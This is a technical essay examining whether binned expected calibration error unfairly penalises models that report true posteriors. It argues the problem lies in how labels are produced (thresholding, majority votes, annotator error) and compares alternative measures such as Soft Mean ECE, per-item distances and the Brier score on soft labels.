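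The two skin-lesion datasets have synthetic votes, nine per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues drew the votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of diagnoses, with an average agreement of 75%. The probabilities depend only on the consensus diagnosis, so a textbook melanoma gets the same expected split as a borderline one. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the error on these datasets too. For one ISIC model, the error fell from 25.9% to 18.7%, compared with 9.8% when fitting to all votes. The size of these errors depends on the assumed confusion rates as much as on the models.

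### Other tests of recalibration on majority labels

In a separate test, Dogah (2026), *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, evaluated three models on each of CIFAR-10H and the two halves of ChaosNLI, using the Brier score against the distribution of votes. Temperature scaling fitted to single "correct" labels did worse than temperature scaling fitted to the votes in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI. The temperature fitted to the votes was 1.26 to 3.48 times the temperature fitted to single labels. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising curve instead of a single number, gave the same pattern.

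This comparison is less controlled than the one by Tao and colleagues. The fit to votes minimised the Brier score on half of the dataset that supplied the test items, while the fit to single labels minimised the log loss on a separate validation set. Those choices may explain some of the difference. The models also picked the right answer out of three only 50% to 53% of the time on one half of ChaosNLI.

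Annotators disagreed even more in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), where five of them rated the severity of 9,553 cyberbullying comments on Instagram and were unanimous on only 4.1%. The researchers trained a model on the majority labels and used the Brier score to measure how far its predictions were from the annotators' votes.

| Recalibration of the model | Brier score against the votes |
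|---|---|
| None | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 |
| 12-parameter map on majority labels | 0.164 |
| 12-parameter map on one vote per comment | 0.146 |
| 12-parameter map on all votes | 0.144 |

Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of what annotators in general would choose. Temperature scaling on majority labels halved the gap between the model's score and this minimum. Most of the improvement available from recalibration therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which can be detected from majority labels. The rest required individual votes, but one per comment was nearly enough.

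The right labels do not guarantee a good fit either, since a single temperature changes every prediction by the same rule. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows that when classes overlap, temperature scaling cannot calibrate certain models, even if it chooses the temperature using the true label probabilities. In the running example, the right temperature fully corrects models B and C, whose logits are wrong by a constant factor, but no temperature can remove model D's upward bias.

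## Which real labels behave like thresholds of the posterior?

The exact posterior keeps a large calibration error only if the labels are less random than the posterior implies. Biopsy results and other records of uncertain events keep all of that randomness, so the error on them tends to zero. Majority votes lose part of it. In the running example, the limiting error is 0.041 with three votes per item, 0.057 with five and 0.102 with 101. Labels made by thresholding a probability or an average score lose nearly all of the randomness.

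### Noise inside the cut

People use "thresholding" for two different processes. Suppose the label in the running example comes from adding random noise e to 2x and checking whether the total is at least zero:

Y = 1[2x + e ≥ 0].

If e follows the standard logistic distribution, for which P(e ≤ t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), its symmetry about zero gives

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(e ≥ −2x) = P(e ≤ 2x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) = η(x).

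Y is a sampled label even though the formula contains a cut-off, and the exact posterior has a limiting error of zero on it. Removing the noise from the formula gives the thresholded label.

Medical labels often come from applying a threshold to a noisy measurement. A model might use age and weight to predict whether a patient's blood pressure reading will exceed a limit. Readings vary among patients of the same age and weight, so the label is still random given x. If the noise is normal rather than logistic, the posterior has a slightly different shape, but a model that reports it still has a limiting error of zero.

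The error returns if the label contains less noise than the model's probability reflects. Multiplying e by s makes the label 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x/s)), which is the earlier model f_c with c = 1/s. The limiting error of η on these labels therefore equals that of f_c on labels sampled from η. This error is 0.057 when the noise is halved and 0.115 when it is removed. Where η = 0.7, halving the noise raises the probability that the label is 1 from 0.7 to 0.84.

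Averaging several readings before thresholding reduces the noise. Suppose a model reports the chance that one reading exceeds the limit, but the label uses the mean of four. If all the randomness is in the readings, averaging halves the noise and the model's error is about 0.06.

Leznik's experiments use a threshold without noise, 1[x ≥ 0]. Leznik lists as a limitation that real outcomes "may or may not correspond to a clean threshold", but adds that the argument holds whenever the outcome is a realisation of the posterior, which is exactly when the error disappears. In the paper's radiologist example, the biopsy result is a sampled label, while the thresholded label would be the radiologist's yes-or-no call, which is "yes" for every scan at 70%.

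Leznik also discusses teacher models, whose output probabilities serve as training targets for a smaller student model. If someone rounds a teacher's 0.73 up to 1, the input fully determines the label. A student that reproduces the 0.73 is then 0.27 away from its label, and adding more such inputs to the test set does not reduce this gap.

### How a majority vote removes randomness

A majority vote lies between these two processes, because each vote is a random draw but counting the votes removes some of the randomness. If m annotators vote independently, each choosing 1 with probability η, and m is odd, the majority label is 1 with probability

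q_m(η) = Σ_i C(m, i) η^i (1 − η)^(m−i), summed from i = (m + 1)/2 to m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i annotators out of m. With η = 0.7 and three votes, all three annotators choose 1 with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, which gives 0.784.

| Votes per item | Chance that the majority label is 1 where η = 0.7 | Limiting error of the exact posterior | Slope fitted to majority labels, as a multiple of the true slope |
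|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.041 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.057 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.075 | 3.0 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 9.1 |
| No randomness left | 1 | 0.115 | no finite value |

The errors in the third column apply to the running example with ten bins. For three votes, the gap between the majority probability and the posterior p is

q_3(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

As before, the share of inputs in a small interval dp is dp/(12p(1 − p)). Its denominator cancels the factor p(1 − p), leaving (2p − 1)/12. Integrating this from 0.5 to 1 and doubling for the other half gives 1/24, or 0.042. The exact value is 0.041 because the posteriors stop just short of 0 and 1.

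With five votes, the error is about half the 0.115 that a true threshold produces. As the number of votes m grows, the error rises slowly towards 0.115, and the remaining gap is about 0.13/√m. The gap shrinks at this rate because the majority label is uncertain only for items whose posterior is within about 1/√m of one half, and the share of such items shrinks at the same rate (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022, *How many labelers do you have?*).

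They study what happens when a logistic model is trained on majority labels. Under their assumptions about the inputs, its slope ends up too steep by a factor that grows like √m, because the model learns the probability of the majority label instead of the probability of a vote. Training on all the individual votes recovers the right slope. (Majority labels have an advantage if the logistic curve is the wrong shape. With more annotators per item, the boundary fitted to majority labels keeps getting more precise, while the one fitted to all the votes stops improving.)

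The last column gives the results of their calculation for the running example, where the factor is close to 0.91√m. With eleven votes the factor is 3.0, so training on majority labels would produce almost exactly Leznik's overconfident model B. On those labels, model B has a limiting error of about 0.002, compared with 0.075 for the exact posterior.

All of this assumes that votes are independent once x is known, which is false if the annotators can see something that the model cannot. Suppose η = 0.7 for some x, but annotators choose 1 with probability 0.9 on half of the items with this x and 0.5 on the other half. Five votes then give a majority label of 1 with probability 0.746 instead of 0.837, and no number of votes raises it above 0.75. In the extreme case, all annotators agree on every item, and their answer is 1 for 70% of the items with this x. The majority label then has the same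 distribution as a single vote, and the exact posterior has no persistent error. Applying the binomial formula to η(x) can therefore overstate how much randomness voting removes.

### Vote shares against majority labels

The ECE of 0.25 for a predictor that reports the vote shares comes from Baan and colleagues, who gave an early demonstration with real votes. Their main test used the part of ChaosNLI drawn from SNLI, an older dataset. The sentence pairs in ChaosNLI were selected because at most three of five annotators had agreed on them, and each pair then received 100 new votes.

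The test compares this predictor with RoBERTa, a language model trained on SNLI. The middle column gives RoBERTa's results with its logits divided by a temperature of 2.0.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Top-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ECE averaged over the three classes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Items with the classes in the annotators' order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
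| Mean distance to the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The distance in the last row is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares, so it runs from 0 to 1. The vote shares have the highest ECE of the three predictors. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's ECE but only about a sixth of its distance to the vote shares. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so the ECE after scaling is the best that temperature scaling could achieve on those items.

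The rescaled model's ECE of 0.03 means that its average confidence is within 0.03 of its accuracy of 0.74. That is close to the average level of agreement among annotators, who give the winning class 75% of the votes. The remaining distance between the model's probabilities and the votes must therefore come mostly from how its uncertainty is distributed across items and classes. Baan and colleagues found that rescaling made RoBERTa give noticeable probability to the class it ranked third, whereas annotators rarely give a third class many votes. Rescaling reduced the number of very bad predictions but also the number that matched the votes almost exactly.

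Bisharat and colleagues found the same weakness in their models of cyberbullying severity. The models' uncertainty barely correlated with how much annotators disagreed about a comment (about 0.12), and recalibration raised the correlation only to 0.14.

To show what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues built two artificial predictors, each from a random 20 of the 100 votes per item. They measured how far each predictor was from the full vote shares on each item, then compared the distributions of these distances. The divergence between the two artificial predictors' distributions was only 0.004, while RoBERTa's distribution diverged from theirs by 0.688, or 0.611 after rescaling. The comparison slightly favours the artificial predictors, because their 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them.

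These majority labels are almost deterministic. On a two-class item where 60% of annotators would choose 1, the majority label is 1 with probability 0.68 for five votes and 0.98 for 101 votes. Only near-ties are still uncertain. For one pair, about whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing, the votes split 35, 31 and 34. The majority label won by one vote, but a predictor that reports these shares has a confidence of 0.35 and counts as correct, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on this item is 0.65.

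The ECE of 0.25 is also specific to disputed items. The vote shares would have a lower ECE on an ordinary test set, where annotators agree about most items. The result shows that the penalty exists in real data and can be larger than an ordinary trained model's.

On the same items, Dogah reports a trained model that got closer to the votes while its ECE got worse. When the temperature of DistilBERT, a small language model, was fitted to the votes instead of to single labels, its Brier score against the votes improved from 0.184 to 0.140, but its ECE on majority labels rose from 0.091 to 0.130. In the other five language-model tests, both measures improved, probably because those models were so overconfident that lowering their confidence also brought them closer to the majority labels.

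### Abuse ratings and skin lesions

Bisharat and colleagues study comments from a larger set of 106,618 Instagram comments. Five crowd workers rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, and a comment counts as cyberbullying if at least three of them rated it mild or higher. This rule applies two thresholds, first reducing each rating to yes or no and then taking a majority. It labelled 11,310 comments as cyberbullying.

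With only five votes, much of the randomness remains. If 60% of all workers would call a comment cyberbullying and votes are independent, a panel of five would reject that label 32% of the time. If 30% would, a panel would still label the comment cyberbullying 16% of the time. A model that correctly reported 0.6 and 0.3 for these comments would have calibration gaps of 0.08 and 0.14, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 if the labels came from thresholding the true shares.

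The severity labels are even less settled. For 20% of the comments in the main study, the winning level had only two of the five votes. The researchers had already left out the 15.5% of cyberbullying comments where levels tied for the most votes. Their models made errors 1.9 times as often on comments where no level received four votes as on the rest. The researchers attribute this partly to majority labels being fragile when votes are split.

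Baan and colleagues' calculation would give a misleading answer with only five votes. The winning severity level gets 62% of the votes on average, so a predictor that reported these shares would have a top-label ECE of about 0.38, if ties count as correct. But this predictor uses the same votes that determined the label. A model that reported the shares in the whole pool of annotators would sometimes predict a different label from the one a panel of five chose, so its accuracy would be below 1.

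For a two-class item with η = 0.7, reporting the shares of the five votes gives an average gap of 0.25 to their majority label, while reporting 0.7 gives a gap of 0.14. The 0.38 for cyberbullying therefore probably overstates the penalty for a model that reports the true shares. ChaosNLI is a better test because with 100 votes both gaps are close to 0.30.

The composition of the panel adds more randomness to the label. On EPIC, a dataset of texts rated as ironic or not, Bisharat and colleagues found that men and women used the label "ironic" about equally often (32% and 30%), but the majority label among men differed from the majority label among women on 26% of items. Some of these differences would arise by chance even if both groups held the same views. But if the groups do differ, the label depends partly on who is on the panel, and a model given only the text doesn't have that information.

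Some datasets mix measured outcomes with expert judgements. Cheng and colleagues describe a set of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases but physicians decide by consensus which lesions are benign. Suppose physicians sent every lesion with a posterior above 0.1 for biopsy and recorded the rest as benign. The labels would be sampled above 0.1 and thresholded below it, so only the lowest of the ten bins would have a persistent gap. With the posteriors of the running example, the limiting error would be 0.009. If physicians ordered biopsies only above 0.5, the limiting error would be 0.058, half the error when all labels are thresholded.

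### Scores for long answers

A long answer from a language model can be partly right, so researchers often give it a graded score. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a confidence of 60% can then mean either a 60% chance that the answer is entirely correct or certainty that the answer is 60% correct.

The two meanings affect calibration differently if someone turns the scores into binary labels, for example by setting the label to 1 when the score is at least 0.5. A model can be calibrated for this label if it reports the probability that the score will be at least 0.5. If it instead reports the expected score, and correctly reports 0.6 for answers that are 60% correct, the label is always 1 and the gap between the report and the label is 0.4. The expected score then plays the same role as the posterior in a thresholded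 label.

Huang and colleagues threshold scores into binary labels for one of their measures. On three of their four datasets, GPT-4 rates each answer, and they treat its ratings as a distribution over scores because judgements vary. They count an answer as good if the mean of this distribution reaches a fixed threshold, 0.8 for these datasets. Averaging removes almost all of the evaluator's randomness.

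Suppose an answer gets the top score of 1 in 60% of ratings and 0.4 in the rest. A label based on one random rating passes the cut of 0.8 60% of the time. The average rating is 0.76, so a label based on the average never passes and is always 0. A model that correctly reports a 60% chance of a rating of at least 0.8 is 0.6 away from the label based on the average.

Huang and colleagues use these labels to test whether a model's confidence picks out the good answers, not to calculate a calibration error. They use separate data to choose the minimum confidence for selecting an answer, which can make up for confidence that is too high or too low throughout. Their version of ECE keeps the score levels separate and compares the model's probability for each level with how often that level occurs.

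*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) labels single factual claims instead of thresholding a score for the whole answer. It uses GPT-4o to split each answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia and Google Search, and labels each claim 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The label is fixed once the claim is known, but it does not come from thresholding a probability that the model should report. Of the claims that a model gives a confidence of 0.7, 70% can be true, so a calibrated model can have a limiting error of zero.

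An answer's score is the share of its claims that are true, and ECE averages these scores within each bin. An answer with confidence 0.6 and six true claims out of ten therefore has a gap of zero between confidence and score. Thresholding the score at 0.5 would change it to 1 and raise the gap to 0.4.

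## Is the metric at fault, or the label?

When labels come from thresholding the posterior, the high calibration error is correct, because a model that outputs 0.7 is miscalibrated for those labels. The mistake is using those labels to judge a model that is meant to report the posterior. The right labels depend on whether the probability is about one annotator's answer, a panel's verdict, or a fact that annotators can get wrong.

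### The category-error argument

Leznik's case against binned ECE has three steps:

1. In some problems the label is itself a probability, such as a radiologist's 70% confidence or a teacher model's output of 0.73. It expresses a degree of certainty and does not record an event.
2. Binned ECE compares predictions with the share of binary outcomes that are positive.
3. Using it in these problems is therefore a category error, which more data cannot repair.

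The first two steps are true, but the third does not follow. Binned ECE needs zeros and ones, so the probabilities must first be converted to labels. The exact posterior's score tends to zero if each label is drawn at random with its given probability, but stays at 0.115 in the running example if the labels are set by a cut-off. Probabilities and outcomes are different kinds of thing in both cases, so that difference cannot explain why the error persists in only one.

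Matching frequencies are enough for a population error of zero, though Leznik's formal version requires label and outcome to be "the same object". For example, a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads comes up heads in 70% of tosses, even though the chance and the tosses are different objects.

Leznik's proposed replacement also shows that the formula is not the problem. It replaces the share of positives in each bin with the mean soft label, and Leznik proves that the two metrics are identical when every label is 0 or 1. On thresholded labels, the exact posterior would therefore have an error of 0.115 under the replacement too. Its error is zero in the experiments because Leznik computes the replacement from soft labels instead.

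### A correct probability for a different variable

Let Y be the sampled label and T the thresholded one. With a cut-off of 0.5, an input with η = 0.7 always has T = 1, so a forecast of 0.7 is exactly right for Y but 0.3 too low for T. The same mismatch would arise if we scored a meteorologist's forecasts against a record of whether the chance of rain was above 50%, instead of whether it rained. Every day with a 70% chance of rain would count as a "yes", so a correct forecast of 70% would be scored as too low.

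Leznik comes close to accepting this reply, writing in the discussion that rejecting the exact posterior because of its score would be "correct under the binary label criterion" and completely wrong under the probabilistic one. The remaining disagreement is about which criterion to use, which cannot be resolved by computing the metric.

However, only someone who knows η(x) can be certain of T, and a trained model has only an estimate. Suppose that, given the evidence, η is roughly normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.1. The best probability for Y is then 0.55, but the best probability for T is the chance that η exceeds 0.5, which is 0.69. A model of T can therefore be right to report a probability between 0 and 1, and binned ECE on thresholded labels is a fair test of such probabilities.

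### Three cases

Suppose a platform removes a comment if most of a panel of five moderators vote to remove it. If 70% of all moderators would remove each of 1,000 comments, and panel members vote independently, the panels will remove about 837 comments, while a model that reports 0.7 for each predicts 700. Panels of 101 would remove nearly all the comments, so the correct forecast would be close to 1. The majority label is the outcome of interest here, so binned ECE should penalise 0.7. But if comment authors can appeal to one randomly chosen moderator, 0.7 is the correct probability that this moderator also votes for removal, even though the correct probability for the five-person panel's verdict is about 0.84.

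When a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, a model that gives a scan a probability of 0.7 is forecasting the biopsy result. If the test set instead records a panel's yes-or-no reading of the scan, the label is at fault because it doesn't record the outcome being forecast. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that such labels treat an image that six of ten experts call positive like one that all ten do. This probably discards information about the biopsy result, since one would expect a lesion with six votes to turn out benign more often than one with ten, but it loses nothing if the goal is to predict the panel's verdict.

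A biopsy result is a sampled label only if pathologists read the tissue correctly. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, in which agreement between readers had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after six months agreed with their own earlier reports on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancers that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and 53% of benign samples with atypical cells.

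Reading errors also give the exact posterior a persistent calibration error. If each label is wrong with probability e, it is positive with probability e + (1 − 2e)η, which differs from η by e|1 − 2η|. In the running example |1 − 2η| averages 1 − 2 × 0.115 = 0.77, so with ten bins the limiting error is 0.77e. If the classes are equally common and readers err independently at the same rate, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to e = 0.15 and a limiting error of 0.11. This is almost as large as the error from thresholding but in the opposite direction, because the labels are more random than η implies and the exact posterior therefore looks overconfident.

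People sometimes disagree persistently about the right label. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe two annotators who each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One finds it offensive both times and the other finds it inoffensive both times. No later test could show who is right. If the population divides evenly between people like these two, the right probability that a randomly chosen person finds the remark offensive is 0.5, but for either annotator it is 0 or 1. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one set of votes may mix subpopulations that the overall distribution does not represent. A majority label is worse, because it presents a 51% majority as a fact about the remark.

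### What do votes measure?

The dispute over votes is mostly about whether they are evidence of a true label. Baan and colleagues assume that annotators draw their answers independently from one distribution for each input. They require a calibration metric to count any model that reports this distribution as perfectly calibrated, and binned ECE on majority labels does not. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the strongest position, that when the uncertainty is genuine, the annotators' distribution is the correct target and not an approximation to one.

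Hanada and Futami assume instead that each item has one true label, which annotators report with errors. An annotator says 1 with probability a if the truth is 0 and with probability b if the truth is 1, whatever the model's prediction. Among items with the same prediction, the expected vote is then

a + (b − a) × (probability that the true label is 1).

They prove that any fixed way of combining votes, including the vote share and the majority, has an expected value of this form, with its own a and b. This expected value equals the true label's probability in general only if a = 0 and b = 1. For the vote share, that requires annotators to make no errors.

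If 70% of the true labels are 1 in a group of inputs that look alike to the model, and annotators err 10% of the time in either direction, a single vote is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The table compares this case with one where the votes are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.66.

| | Draws from one distribution | Reports of a hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one vote is 1 | 66% | 66% |
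| Chance that a majority of three is 1 | 73% | 69% |
| Chance that a very large majority vote is 1 | 100% | 70% |
| Share of positive votes on one item, with many votes | 66% | 90% or 10% |

We can't tell the two accounts apart with only one vote per item, but whether to use majority voting depends on which is right. Voting moves the label away from the target of 66% in the left column, whereas in the right column it removes annotators' errors and brings the label closer to the target of 70%.

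They also lead to opposite advice about recalibration. Tao and colleagues measured error against the votes, and their models improved when they fitted the temperature to votes instead of majority labels. Hanada and Futami simulated annotators for four tabular datasets and treated the original labels as true. Fitting the temperature to the averaged annotations increased the error against the original labels on all four, for example from 6.6% to 12.2% on an income dataset. On CIFAR-10 photographs with three real votes each, they adjusted a model's animal-or-vehicle probabilities in fixed bins to match the votes. The error against the votes fell from 2.8% to 0.45%, but the error against the original labels rose.

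Both sets of results are correct for their own targets. For photographs, the hidden fact seems the more natural target, because each picture shows either an animal or a vehicle, even if shrinking has made it hard to recognise. Tao and colleagues call a randomly drawn vote the "true label" and describe disagreement as inherent to the task, not noise. Those terms suit a question of opinion better than they suit a photograph or a skin lesion.

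Votes can also misstate the probability of a fact even when annotators are careful. Suppose 100 radiologists see a type of scan that is malignant 70% of the time. If each knows this and must answer yes or no, all of them will say yes. The vote share is then 1, although the posterior is 0.7, because every radiologist has applied a cut-off of 0.5. The ChaosNLI instructions, which Baan and colleagues reproduce, similarly tell annotators who feel uncertain to choose the best category. The resulting vote shares show how often people's best guesses differ, but not how unsure each person was.

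### Evidence for signal or noise

An independent record of the fact is the best evidence, where one exists. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out that a reader and an AI system can agree while both are wrong, so agreement is a poor substitute. Without such a record, the pattern of disagreement can still help.

If each item has a hidden true label and annotators err at constant rates, the vote shares for a two-class question should cluster around two values when there are many votes per item. A continuous spread of shares is evidence against constant error rates, but not against a hidden true label, since some items may be harder to judge than others. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) supports treating disagreement as more than noise by citing a finding that disagreement about language inference persists as ratings accumulate. That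 finding does not rule out a true label either, because annotators who err independently 10% of the time will also keep disagreeing, however many of them vote.

Asking the same people again is more informative. An annotator who gives a different answer each time is probably guessing or inattentive, while one who repeats an answer and can defend it probably holds a view. The annotator's reasons matter too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or misreading the instructions. It cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

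Chew and colleagues tested for shared and individual truths using VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Four annotators labelled the pairs and explained their answers. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The researchers then estimated how much approval varied by item, judge, writer, and pairing of writer and judge.

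| Source of variation | Variance (log-odds scale) |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Writer | 0.02 |

By Chew and colleagues' criterion, the item variance should dominate if there is a single shared truth, and the writer and pairing variances should dominate if truths are individual. They conclude that individual truths describe the dataset better, but the figures fit neither pattern. The item variance is four times the pairing variance, and the large judge variance may only mean that some of the four judges were stricter than others. Another result supports their conclusion better. Annotators had about a third lower odds of rejecting their own earlier label when the item was ambiguous, whereas one would expect higher odds if disagreement came from mistakes. Chew and colleagues call the test evidence, not proof, because annotators may also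 agree through a shared shortcut, such as relying on words that the two sentences have in common.

Differences between groups of annotators also suggest something systematic, though experts and novices may differ because one group is right. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove unreliable answers while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, this recovered the groups' true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues against classifying disagreement as signal or noise in advance, which is sensible because most datasets probably contain both.

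### Is this a conflict between Bayesian and frequentist probability?

Leznik traces the problem to two interpretations of probability. Frequentists treat a probability as a long-run frequency, while Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, like the radiologist's 70%, which doesn't require a series of identical scans. On this account, binned ECE is frequentist and so unsuited to evaluating beliefs.

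The calibration test needs only scans that received the same probability, not identical scans. A Bayesian who gives each of 1,000 scans a 70% chance of malignancy expects about 700 to be malignant, and would want to know if only 400 were. The exact posterior's limiting calibration error depends on how the labels were made, not on one's interpretation of probability. The posterior in Leznik's simulation comes from Bayes' theorem with known class frequencies, which frequentists also accept.

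Leznik later retreats from the claim, saying that the Bayesian account motivates the argument but is not required for it. The paper's frequentist example, a population in which 70% of cases with a given profile are positive, works against the argument. A model that reports 0.7 for those cases matches the observed outcomes, so binned ECE does not penalise it in the limit.

The interpretation matters more when the label is a stated belief. Leznik writes that there is no binary truth beneath such a label and that "the label is the answer". In the radiologist example, however, there is a binary truth, which the biopsy reveals. If the radiologist says 70% for scans that prove malignant 40% of the time, a model that copies the 70% will match the soft labels perfectly but overestimate how often the scans are malignant. This error can be detected only by comparing the model's predictions with the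 binary biopsy results.

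## What can be measured instead?

Thresholded labels show only which side of the cut-off the posterior lies on, so no score can recover the posterior from them alone. A better measure needs more information, such as soft labels or individual votes. With that information, binned scores stop penalising the exact posterior, but they still rate a constant prediction just as highly. The Brier score does not penalise the exact posterior, and it rates the exact posterior above a constant prediction.

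### What thresholded labels leave out

In the running example with a cut-off of 0.5, the exact posterior and the overconfident model B, whose logits are three times too large, both cross 0.5 at x = 0. Every thresholded label would therefore be the same if B's curve were the true posterior. A score computed from the predictions and these labels would also be the same, so a score that ranks B second when B is wrong would still rank it second if B were exactly right. This applies to any two posteriors that cross the cut-off τ at the same inputs, and a larger test set does not help.

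The Brier score also penalises the exact posterior when labels are thresholded. If an input's label is always 1, the squared difference (f − 1)² is smallest when the model reports f = 1, whatever the posterior is. On thresholded labels, the Brier score is 0.032 for the exact posterior, 0.011 for model B and 0 for a classifier that outputs only 0 and 1.

The truthful measure from Hartline and colleagues, averaged two-bin error, fails in the same way. It rewards reporting the labels' true probabilities, and for thresholded labels these are 0 or 1 once x is known. On large samples, the error tends to 0.0018 for the exact posterior and 0.0002 for model B.

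Knowing the form of the posterior can help if the cut-off is not 0.5. With τ = 0.8, the labels in the running example switch from 0 to 1 at x = 0.693. Someone who knew that the posterior had the form 1/(1 + exp(−kx)) could solve for k = ln(4)/0.693 = 2. At τ = 0.5, knowing the form doesn't help, because the labels switch at x = 0 for every k.

Majority labels from a small panel keep some of the information about the posterior that thresholding removes. If three annotators vote independently and 78.4% of the majority labels are 1 among items with the same posterior η, inverting the voting formula gives η = 0.7. With 101 annotators, only about 1 in 77,000 items with η = 0.7 would get the label 0, so no realistic test set would be large enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. This is one reason to keep the individual votes, which Cheng and colleagues also recommend for training calibrated models.

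### Soft Mean ECE

Leznik's replacement for binned ECE needs a soft label for every test item. With s_b for the mean soft label in bin b, the formula is

Soft Mean ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |p_b − s_b|.

If the soft labels are exact posteriors, a model that reports them has p_b = s_b in every bin, so its score is zero at any sample size, as Leznik points out. The 2024 paper *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* had already used the same formula for partly correct answers.

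Its main weakness, which binned ECE shares, is that a model can score zero without using the input. In the running example, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a limiting score of zero, just like the exact posterior. Leznik's experiments could not reveal this problem because none of the five models makes constant predictions.

The score also depends on the soft labels being right. If they come from an overconfident teacher model, a student that reports the exact posterior scores worse than one that copies the teacher, which gets a perfect score of zero. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that labels generated by a model can pass on its biases instead of reflecting human uncertainty.

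### Individual votes

Soft labels often come from votes. If every item has the same number of votes, Soft Mean ECE is ordinary binned ECE with each vote counted as a separate case, because the mean vote share in a bin equals the share of positive votes among all the votes in that bin.

One raw annotation per item is enough to remove the persistent error, if it is a random draw from the posterior. More annotations per item only reduce the noise. In the running example, with n items and m independent annotations on each, the exact posterior's expected score is about 0.73/√(nm). Five annotations on each of 500 items give 0.015, and so does one annotation on each of 2,500 items.

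The second design is safer if the votes on an item are not independent given x, because five votes on one item then carry less information than votes on five different items. But a single vote per item gives no information about how much annotators disagree.

If only soft labels are available and the software accepts only zeros and ones, one can draw each item's label at random, using its soft label as the probability of a one. Averaging the scores from 100 separate draws does not reduce the upward bias, because the absolute values are taken before the averaging. With 500 items and exact soft labels, the exact posterior's average score would still be about 0.032. Combining all 100 draws into one test set before binning would lower it to about 0.003.

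### Distances for single items

Binned scores let a constant score zero because they average over items before comparing. Measuring the distance for each item first removes this loophole. For two classes, the main measure from Baan and colleagues reduces to

mean distance = (1/n) Σ_i |f(x_i) − s_i|,

where s_i is the share of annotators who chose class 1. With exact soft labels, the mean distance is zero only if the model reports the posterior for every item. The constant 0.5 has a mean distance of 0.385 in the running example.

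This measure needs many votes per item because sampling noise in s_i no longer averages out. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. That holds when s_i is the exact distribution of annotators' answers, but not when s_i comes from a few votes. The median of the vote share minimises the expected absolute distance, and it can differ from the mean. The table shows this for an item with η = 0.7.

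| Votes on the item | Report with the smallest expected distance | Expected distance if the model reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.036 |

With one vote per item, a report of 1 scores best, which is the same bias towards certainty that thresholded labels produce. With five votes, 0.8 still scores better than the true 0.7. The problem is negligible in Baan and colleagues' own experiment, which had 100 votes per item, but they acknowledge that most datasets have too few votes for a reliable estimate. They recommend collecting several annotations per item for at least a small test set.

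They also compare the entropy of the model's prediction with the entropy of the votes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the classes. Temperature scaling reduced the mean absolute difference for their RoBERTa model from 0.30 to 0.21. This measure shows whether a model is uncertain about the right items, but it does not depend on which class the model favours. With two classes, a prediction of 0.7 for an item with a vote share of 0.3 gives an entropy difference of zero.

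### The Brier score on soft labels

Squaring the distances solves the problem with the median. The Brier score on soft labels is

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − s_i)².

If s_i is the share of m independent votes, the expected value of one term is

(f − η)² + η(1 − η)/m.

The second part does not depend on the model, so reporting η is best for any number of votes. With one vote per item, this is the ordinary Brier score on sampled labels.

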